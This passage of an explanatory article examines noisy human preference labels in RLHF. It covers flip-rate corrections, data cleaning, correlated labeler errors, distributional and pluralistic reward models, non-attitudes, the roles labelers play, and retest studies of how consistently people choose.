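and for a recorded label of B it swaps the two penalties. When the model's score gap is 1.2, L_A is 0.26 and L_B is 1.46. With e = 0.1, the corrected penalties are 0.11 for an A label and 1.61 for a B label. If A is the true label, nine records in ten will show A and one will show B, so the average penalty is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.26. That is the penalty a clean label would have given, so the flips cancel on average.

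Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training with a flip rate of e needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without noise. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 2.8 at 20%, which a large company can easily afford, but it rises to 25 at 40%. It is unclear which of these figures applies in practice, because estimates of the noise differ. The textbook's upper limit is 20%, while *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that put corrupted or inconsistent pairs at 20% to 40% of modern datasets.

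In the main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, after reversing 40% of the labels at random. An automatic sentiment classifier served as the ground truth. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels. Label smoothing, an older remedy that treats every label as somewhat uncertain, reached 0.83. The result is impressive, but the noise was exactly the kind that the correction assumes. The method also requires the value of e, which developers in practice choose by trying several values.

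Cao and colleagues estimate reliability during training. Their method, RE-PO, is Dawid and Skene's procedure with the language model as an extra voter. If a labeler's estimated reliability is η and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the chance that the label is correct is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If η is 0.9 and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.05, then w is 0.32, so training gives a weight of 32% to the recorded choice and 68% to the other one. The labeler's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels. Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 labelers, and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. A Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with this method.

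On data without labeler identities, they treated all the labels as coming from one person. The largest gain was 7 points, for a Mistral model with the initial reliability set to 0.9. With initial values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the gain was between 2 and 3 points, so much of the 7-point gain depends on tuning this value.

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair, predicting it from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is, and the gap between the scores. In one simulation they reversed 40% of the labels in a way that depended on such features. The fixed-rate correction then picked the preferred answer in 48% of clean test pairs, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 71% for their own method. They had generated the flips with the same type of formula that their method fits, so the 71% is a best case. The fixed-rate result is more informative because it shows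 that a wrong noise model can give worse results than no noise model.

### What happens when developers clean the data

A more direct remedy is to find the bad labels and remove or reverse them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of doing this on four preference datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 rather than from people. For each method, they cleaned the data, trained a Llama 3 model on it with DPO and compared the result with a model trained on the original data. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the answers, and GPT-4o judged 200 pairs of answers.

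Some of the 13 methods use GPT-4o to score both answers and flag a label when the rejected answer scores higher. Others use reward models, either trained on the dataset or taken from a public ranking. The rest don't check whether the label is correct. They look for informative prompts, or for answers that are neither too easy nor impossible for a language model to predict from the prompt. The average reward scores for some of these methods were as follows.

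| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six public reward models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
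| Remove pairs with the smallest reward gap | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removal by majority vote had the best score on every dataset. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the resulting models won or tied 65% to 77% of the time, although counting ties with wins makes the cleaned model look better. The benefit mostly held for other base models and training methods. Voting also took little computing time, less than six hours on four high-end processors for all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset.

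This is useful to anyone who wants to use labels well, but it fits less well with the idea that bad labels are flipped labels. If they were, reversing them would repair the data and keep every pair, so it should work at least as well as removing them. Removal usually worked better, and on PKU-SafeRLHF reversal halved the score. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Reversing a label can't fix a prompt that has no good answer. Keeping 6,000 complex prompts, chosen without using the labels, also beat the full Anthropic dataset.

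Yeh and Li tested the flip-corrected training of Chowdhury and colleagues, among other methods. On uncleaned data it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets (4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's), and cleaning the data improved its score on all four. A badly chosen flip rate might explain the low scores, but real datasets contain problems that the random-flip formula leaves out.

The benchmark also has a circularity that is hard to avoid, because reward models voted on the labels and another reward model scored the results. If they all give higher scores to the same style, removing the labels that go against that style will raise the benchmark score whether or not those labels were mistakes. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones on only 50 prompts. They acknowledge that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they cannot say how many errors each method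 caught or how many correct labels it removed.

### The assumptions that carry the weight

The fixed-rate formula assumes that errors are symmetric and unrelated to the content of the answers. Voting also requires errors to be independent between labelers, as does Dawid and Skene's procedure.

Symmetry is the easiest assumption to drop. Suppose labelers wrongly reject the better answer 5% of the time when it appears first and 25% of the time when second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that randomly swapping the order of the answers, and adjusting the labels to match, makes this kind of noise symmetric. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, the flip rate becomes 15% for both positions, and the usual correction applies.

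Swapping the order of the answers does not help if the error depends on their content, as when labelers favour the longer answer wherever it appears. Xu and colleagues call it "ungrounded" to assume that errors are unrelated to content, but their own model includes how much the two answers differ in length and not which one is longer. It can therefore represent labelers who are confused by long answers, but not labelers who prefer them. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the chosen answers were longer on average in all four datasets they studied. This may reflect a bias towards length, or the longer answers may have been better.

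The most important assumption is that labelers' errors are independent. If they are, the majority of five labelers who are each right 80% of the time is right on 94% of pairs. But each labeler might be right 95% of the time on 80% of pairs and only 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the wrong answer in those pairs is longer and more confident. Each labeler would still be right on 80% of pairs overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20), but the majority of five would be right on only about 81%. The majority of a hundred labelers would be right on 80%, because it would get practically all the misleading pairs wrong.

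The agreement figures don't reveal this. Two of these labelers agree on 86% of pairs, compared with 68% if their errors were independent, so the dataset looks better than one with independent errors. The three-labeler calculation above would put each person's accuracy at 92%. Passonneau and Carpenter saw the same effect in a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names and so agreed in error more than expected.

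The problem is worse when only some of the labelers share an error. In a thesis on the evaluation of diagnostic tests, Torrance (1994) found that methods of this family underestimate the error rates of observers whose mistakes are linked and overestimate those of independent observers. In an extreme case, two labelers who are right 70% of the time give identical labels, and a third, independent labeler is right 90% of the time. The calculation estimates that the first two are always right and the third is right 66% of the time, so the best labeler gets the least weight.

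### Adding parameters for labelers and items

Defenders of the noise-model view can reply that these are faults of simple models. A richer model can give each item its own difficulty, each labeler a personal taste for length, and each group of labelers a common tendency. Chew and colleagues' model moves toward this with separate terms for items, labelers and occasions. This reply is fair, but each new parameter has to be estimated from something in the data.

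Fitting and testing a noise model requires enough labelers per item. If k labelers judge every item and choose between two labels, there are 2^k possible patterns of answers and 2^k − 1 independent frequencies. Dawid and Skene's model has 2k + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each labeler and the proportion of items in the first class. Two labelers give 3 frequencies for 5 unknowns, too few to fit the model. Three give 7 frequencies for 7 unknowns, which can be enough to fit the model but leaves none to test whether errors are independent. Five give 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns, so an analyst can start to look for labelers whose errors are correlated.

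The records must also show who gave each label, and the labelers must overlap in the pairs they judge. Some labelers must judge the same pair twice, as Chew and colleagues' model requires. If labelers' momentary lapses favor one kind of answer, the model needs a term for that too.

RE-PO can run on a dataset with one anonymous label per pair only because it uses the language model's prediction in place of the missing votes. That prediction is not independent of the labels, so a model that has learned from them to prefer long answers will give a high w to labels that favour long answers. Cao and colleagues' proof that the method recovers true reliabilities assumes a perfectly calibrated model, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned one could increase confidence in wrong labels.

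Even unlimited overlap does not remove a bias that every labeler shares. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and every labeler unknowingly adds 1.0 to A because it is longer. The labels will be exactly what they would be if A were better by 1.5 and length had no effect. A more flexible noise model can describe both cases, but telling them apart requires evidence besides the labels, such as expert checks of a sample of the answers.

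## The views that there is no single preference to measure

A noise model assumes that each pair has a correct label, and a measurement requires a measurand, the quantity being measured. Several researchers doubt that preference labels have either, for different reasons. Some hold that people want different things, so the target should be a distribution of preferences. Others hold that many labelers have no particular preference and choose only because the task requires it. Labelers may also be making a decision, as voters do, rather than reporting something that could be true or false.

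### Disagreement as information

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students badly, although no labeler has made a mistake. Income affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The paper calls any such missing influence *hidden context*. Other examples are the labeler's identity, the instructions for one part of the dataset, and momentary confusion.

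Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit when the grant information appears, while the poorer 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the labels favor the other content, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores the grant information ln 4, or 1.39, below it. If the poorer 20% gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the company would be right to leave the grant out, yet every label would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited labels.

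They also prove that if labelers compare all pairs of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% against each rival, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%, so the reward model scores B highest even though most people prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would come first, whereas weighing a third object doesn't change which of two others is heavier.

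Labelers who understand this rule have a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

The ranking does follow average benefit when hidden context makes people's values vary independently and in the same way for every answer, as in the simplest version of Thurstone's model. The grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the value of grant information varies far more between students than the value of other content.

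Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one score. In one version, the reward model returns a mean and a spread for each answer, and training uses Thurstone's formula with the correlation set to zero. The chance of choosing answer A over answer B then depends on the gap between their means divided by their combined spread. The network has to infer the spreads from many pairs because a single pair can't determine them. A gap of 1 with a combined spread of 1, for example, gives the same 84% chance as a gap of 3 with a combined spread of 3. An answer with a large spread beats answers with lower means less often, and answers with higher means more often, than it would if its spread were smaller.

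Siththaranjan and colleagues tried DPL on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Labelers had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include the criterion. They summarized each fit by r², the part of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the combined data. The drop on the combined data shows that DPL detected the mixture of two criteria. A second version of DPL, which assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. The drop appears with both versions, but the level of r² depends on the version, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for describing one.

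Using the spread can also make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution in the second version, that figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness labels fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide spread doesn't prove that people disagree, though, because one person's inconsistent labels also widen it.

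Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models that disagree with one another as people do. Let p* be the true share of labelers who prefer A to B for a given prompt. Each reward model in the set has a weight, and the weights add up to one. Let p̂ be the total weight of the reward models that score A above B. The set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

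average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers from the starting model.

Suppose three reward models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the models weighted 0.5 and 0.2 should score A higher, and the model weighted 0.3 should score B higher. If people split evenly between C and D on another prompt, the model weighted 0.5 should favour one answer, and the remaining two should favour the other. A single reward model that only ranks the answers predicts that the share preferring A, p̂, is either 0 or 1, so its squared error on the 70% pair is at least 0.3², or 0.09.

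Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward models on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison is lenient, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the share of people who prefer an answer, such as 70%, as well as rank the answers. A set of reward models has an advantage over a Bradley-Terry model when no single scale fits. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best Bradley-Terry scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair, while three equally weighted reward models reproduce all the shares exactly.

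The shares that the reward models are fitted to match are rough measurements. The three datasets with human labels averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 labels per pair. With four labelers and a true share of 70%, the observed share has a standard uncertainty of 23 percentage points. The reward models also don't correspond to real groups of people. If half the labelers prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, we can't tell from anonymous labels whether the same people chose A and C. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people would produce the same shares, and they accept any set of reward models that matches those shares.

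Their definition also assumes that every labeler has a settled preference, so it counts labeling mistakes as preferences. If everyone prefers A but 5% misclick, a perfectly calibrated set gives 5% of its weight to an answer that nobody wants. If the 5% are a real minority, a random-flip correction wrongly treats their preferences as errors. Chew and colleagues' individual-truth model could separate the two cases, but only with repeated judgments from the same people.

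Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined how well anyone can measure such differences. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The weight people gave to length averaged 0.23, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

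Individual people's weights were much harder to measure. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights for length and 11 other features from two random halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The median participant held six conversations, and simulations in which people really differed by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the average person improved it by 1.11 points. This much data can be enough to estimate how much a population varies, even when it is too little to estimate any one person's weights.

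### Labels with no preference behind them

Both these methods assume that labelers have preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that many don't have them, especially on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment.

The classic evidence comes from a 1964 analysis by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Gradual changes of mind could not explain this, because people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. Converse proposed that some people held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. If so, only about 30% held a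 firm view on a typical question, since half of the other 70% would take the same side twice by chance (0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65). Researchers call these random answers *non-attitudes*.

Converse argued against blaming unstable answers on badly written questions, because people who had shown an independent interest in a subject gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Repeatability therefore depends on who is answering as well as on the instrument, so a developer can't assume that a figure from one group of labelers or one set of topics applies to another.

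With one label per person, non-attitudes can't be distinguished from noise. Suppose 40% of labelers have no view and click at random, and 80% of the rest prefer A. The share choosing A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. A random-flip model with an error rate of 20% also fits this result, and correcting for those errors gives an estimate of 80% preferring A. But only 48% of all labelers prefer A, because the correction wrongly assumes that everyone has a preference. Non-attitudes may also not split evenly. In Ghafouri and colleagues' experiments, the less consistent labelers rated prompts as less harmful.

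Other labelers have relevant values but no finished preference until someone asks. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with two possibilities described by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Values might already exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. Or people might construct their values while answering. Treating a label like a thermometer reading makes sense only in the first case, and Slovic's review favours the second.

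Slovic's main evidence is the *preference reversal*. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets with chips worth 25 cents each. One gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when they set a price and on the odds when they choose.

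The same happens without gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked it. Slovic contrasts this with weighing, where a pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order. Preference labels can also be choices or scores, so a developer who switches from one to the other may be measuring something different.

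After much effort, economists made the reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This suggests people can learn to be consistent, but it doesn't show they had a settled preference beforehand. Slovic's conclusion covers decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. It applies less well when one chatbot answer is plainly wrong and the other is right. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that labels on clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

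They sort labels into four categories, shown here with examples from preference labeling.

| Category | What happens | Example | Information about values | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no preference but answers anyway | Choosing between two routine greetings | None | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A cautious answer seems balanced on Monday and evasive on Friday | Weak | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
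| Measurement artifact | The task or its execution goes wrong | The labeler scores an answer without reading it | None | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
| Genuine preference | The label reflects the labeler's values or tastes, which may not be firm yet | The labeler always wants advice to come with reasons | Strong | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four categories call for different treatment, so a richer noise model covering all of them would not be enough. Training on a weak preference for A is defensible if a person picks A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, but not if the person picks A whenever it appears first.

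The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both produce changing answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by asking whether the item offers any plausible basis for a preference. The researcher therefore decides in advance what people can care about. Their formal model also lets each labeler prefer one answer, prefer the other, or have no preference, with no separate value for finding the two equally good. A labeler who finds them equally good will click at random, like one with no preference, but has a real opinion, which implies that the reward gap should be zero.

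Genuine preferences, on their account, should last over time, survive rewording, fit with related attitudes and predict behaviour. Some preferences about AI pass at least part of this test. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI model should behave; 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This figure probably overstates stability, because agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing the same answer afresh. It also concerns general wishes, which a person can hold firmly while having no view on a particular pair of answers.

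Repeating a question to the same labeler doesn't reveal whether different labelers interpret it differently. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do next. Answer A lists the practical options and their costs, and answer B offers comfort. A labeler who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks A every time, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks B every time. Both labelers are perfectly repeatable and report a real preference, but they measure different quantities under the same name. Psychologists call this a failure of *measurement invariance*.

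To find out whether labelers understood a word in the instructions differently, a developer has to ask them what they took it to mean, or check whether groups with similar overall standards still answer particular items differently. Rewriting the instructions helps if labelers read them differently, but if they want different things, the developer might build models that adapt to each user.

### Whether labelers report or decide

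*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers, called extension, evidence and authority. The meaning of "error" changes with the role. When labelers act as an authority, their labels are like citizens' votes, which are not judged for accuracy.

Under *extension*, labelers answer as the developer would if it had the time. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when selecting labelers. An error is a label that the developer would overrule, and the developer can supply a reference by labeling a sample of pairs. The measurement view fits this role well. The main difficulty is that a developer is many people, and where they disagree, the measurand is only partly defined.

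Under *evidence*, labelers tell the developer something it doesn't already know. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, an error is a mismatch with the facts, and developers should prefer labelers with medical knowledge. If the question concerns a community's standards, what counts as an error depends on the wording. A labeler asked "Would most people here find this offensive?" can be wrong about other people, but one asked "Do you find this offensive?" is unlikely to be wrong except through a slip or a careless reading. The error then lies in the sample, which may be too small or contain the wrong people. For this purpose, Coyne advises against checking labelers against reference answers or one another.

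Under *authority*, labelers act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne requires that the group be random or representative and that the developer agree to be bound by it. Most of what would usually count as error doesn't count as error here. For example, a member who changes their mind next month has made a new decision, which isn't a failure of repeatability. Procedural errors, such as a misclick or a biased draw of members, are still possible. Coyne adds that a ruling on what is "harmful" must rest on a reasonable reading of the word.

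The uncertainty also means something different in each role. Suppose 55 of 100 labelers choose A. If their labels are evidence about a large population, the estimated share who prefer A is 55%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 percentage points, so the majority might favour B. If the labels are those 100 people's decision, A wins, just as a jury's verdict is a decision and not an estimate of what all possible juries would say. Another panel might have chosen B, which raises a question of fairness, but a larger sample would not correct an error in this panel's decision.

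Few labeling projects meet Coyne's conditions for authority. Contractors whom a company selects and trains don't represent the public, and the company seldom agrees to be bound by their judgments. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne gives as an example, models each labeler separately, but a practitioner still chooses which groups decide and in what proportions.

Datasets that mix the roles are a more common problem. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's instructions didn't make clear whose standard of helpfulness or harm the labelers should apply. One labeler might follow company policy while another gives a personal view. Coyne suspects this confusion partly explains why labelers often agree so little. The confusion also leaves the dataset without a definite error rate, because a label can be right as a personal view but wrong as a statement of company policy.

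Coyne recommends splitting the work by question. The company could use annotators as extensions of its own judgment on style, ask knowledgeable people about facts, survey a community about what it finds offensive, and let a representative panel decide how the model handles political controversy. Someone would still have to decide how much each part counts in the final reward, and Coyne accepts that this decision also needs one of the three roles.

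### A narrower measurand

Defenders of the measurement view can accept most of these points and define the measurand more narrowly. It might be the share of a certain chatbot's weekly users among UK adults who would choose A over B in December 2026. The answers would appear in random order, "helpful" would be defined in writing, and "no preference" would be a third option. Halpern and colleagues' p* is close to this, except that its population is the pool of labelers and its conditions are mostly unstated.

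Under this definition, disagreement is the quantity being measured. The wording and form of the question are stated conditions, like the 20 °C in the definition of a rod's length. The definition also counts people with no view, so the result in the earlier example would be 48% for A, 12% for B and 40% with no preference, instead of a misleading 68% or 80% for A. Some people without a view will still pick an answer to be cooperative, but Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option changed the results dramatically. The shares must be counted correctly even when the panel has authority.

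The narrower definition covers neither whether an answer is correct nor how much people care. A share of 90% doesn't make a medication dose correct, so questions of fact need their own measurand. In the Pell Grant example, the share is 20% whether the poorer students gain 2 units or 20, so a developer who needs to know the difference has to ask about it directly or observe what happens to the students.

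The result also applies only under the stated conditions. An engineer who knows how steel expands can convert a length at 20 °C into a length at 23 °C, but nobody has a similar formula for converting choices into ratings, or quick judgments into considered ones. Yet a reward model trained on quick choices will then score answers for users in different situations. A developer who has measured a share well can say what a named group chose under certain conditions, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model has learned what people value.

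Knowing what share of people prefer each answer in a pair isn't enough to determine a reward either. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a developer who knows every share exactly still has to choose between a rule that puts A first and one that puts B first.

Finally, someone has to choose the population. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of all users want the information, but all of the low-income students do. Even if both shares were accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, the company would still have to decide whose preference should guide the chatbot.

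## Do labelers give the same answer twice?

Even if a developer defines the measurand narrowly, a single click is a useful measurement only if the labeler would probably make the same choice again. Most preference datasets contain no evidence of this because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. The evidence comes from a small retest of chatbot answers, a larger study in which people chose between patients, and a search for repeats in two existing datasets.

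### Ten people and 75 pairs of answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, a profile of themselves and a list of recent events. A model answered each question once with access to some of this material and once without. The participant compared the two answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

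The labelers preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". Close calls plausibly change more often, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they do. But the sample is too small to tell how large the difference is. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 15-point gap would have a standard uncertainty of 11 points. The judgments came from only ten people, all of whom had agreed to come back, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

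The 24 changed answers included ties as well as reversals. All 75 pairs had a winner the first time, and a person who answered "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. The researchers don't give the split, but ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If ties were as common in the retest, they accounted for 13 or 14 of the changed answers, and only about ten were reversals.

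### Repeated choices between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, though not on chatbot answers. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 choices, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time to make the scenarios harder to remember. The results cover only the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

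On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

These figures don't transfer directly to preference labels. Keswani and colleagues picked the six scenarios from 17 in a pilot, partly to cover a wide range of disagreement between people, so the average of the six isn't an estimate for typical kidney choices. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, which would make answers look more consistent. Shuffling the order of the patients could make answers look less consistent, because someone who always clicked on the left-hand patient would appear to answer at random.

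### One scale for both studies

The 68% in the chatbot study is how often two answers match, while the 6% to 20% in the kidney study is how often one answer departs from the person's usual choice. To compare them, suppose a person departs from their usual choice with probability s, independently each time. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, and either the first or the second can be the odd one out, so

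retest disagreement = 2s(1 − s)

An s of 20% becomes 32%, and an s of 6% becomes 11%. The table adds Converse's political interviews.

| Test | Time between answers | Two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, steadiest scenario | Minutes to two weeks | 11% |
| Kidney patients, least steady scenario | Minutes to two weeks | 32% |
| Chatbot answers, "much better" at first | Three days | 26% |
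| Chatbot answers, "slightly better" at first | Three days | 41% |
| Chatbot answers, all pairs | Three days | 32% |
| Political opinions, typical question | About two years | 35% |

Random clicking would give 50%, so the least steady kidney scenario and the chatbot answers are nearer to that than to perfect repeatability.

The kidney figures are approximate because the formula uses the same s for everyone. If 60% of people always gave the same answer and 40% tossed a coin, the average s would still be 20%, but two answers from the same person would differ only 20% of the time. The small number of repeats has the opposite effect. Someone who tossed a coin each of the six times they saw a scenario would usually give one answer more often than the other by chance, and would depart from that answer only 34% of the time on average. A reported 20% is therefore closer to guessing than it looks.

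### How repeatability limits a model's accuracy

If labelers don't fully agree with themselves, no model can predict every label. A reward model trained for the chatbot study predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. The limit on a model's accuracy can be higher than the retest rate, because a retest compares one noisy answer with another, whereas a good model could predict the answer the labeler usually gives.

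Let q be the probability that a labeler gives their usual answer to a particular pair, so that q is between 0.5 and 1. The best possible predictor always names the usual answer and is right with probability q. Two independent answers from the labeler agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.8 for every pair, the labeler agrees with themselves 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, and the best predictor is right 80% of the time. That is the highest accuracy possible with 68% agreement. The agreement formula curves upward, so if q varies between pairs while its average stays at 0.8, agreement rises above 68%. If q varies and agreement is still 68%, the average q must be below 0.8, and so must the best predictor's accuracy.

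The limit on a predictor's accuracy is lowest when the labeler's consistency varies most between pairs, with the labeler always giving the same answer to some pairs and choosing at random on the rest. If f is the share of pairs that always get the same answer, the agreement rate is f + (1 − f)/2, which equals 68% when f is 36%. The best predictor gets all of those pairs right and half of the other 64%, so its accuracy is also 68%. The limit can't be lower than this. If q is the probability of the labeler's more likely answer to a pair, then q minus the agreement rate for that pair is (1 − q)(2q − 1), which is never negative because q is at least one half.

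For a retest agreement of r, then, the best possible accuracy lies between

r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The 73.9% agreement on "much better" pairs implies that the highest score a model could reach is between 74% and 85%. A model that scores 72.8% may therefore have between 1 and 12 points of room to improve.

We can use the same reasoning to estimate how often the model predicts the labelers' usual choice. If q is 0.846 for every pair, a score of 72.8% means the model predicts the usual choice for 83% of pairs. If labelers always make the same choice on some pairs and choose at random on the others, the same score means the model is right on 98% of the pairs where labelers are consistent. We can't tell from the score alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

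Even this range is uncertain, for two reasons. First, the reward model's test left out ties, but the retest counted a switch to a tie as a changed answer. If six of the 12 changed "much better" answers were ties, then people picked a side again in 40 cases and picked the same side in 34 of them, or 85%. The limit would then be between 85% and 92%. Second, the derivation assumes that the two answers are independent. If people remembered their first choices, the retest overstates their repeatability and the limit is too high. If their opinions changed during the three days, first-day labels could be more predictable than the limit implies.

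The limit also applies only when a model has to predict single labels. If a developer tests the model on the majority choice from many repeats, much of the noise disappears.

Keswani and colleagues also divided participants by how steady their answers were and how steady their decision rules appeared to be, and trained a small neural network on each person's choices. The error rate on unseen choices was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both than for people who were steady on both. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. Some of the extra error comes from inconsistency in the test answers, since even a perfect model of an unsteady person's tendencies would often fail to predict their next answer.

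### Repeats in two existing datasets

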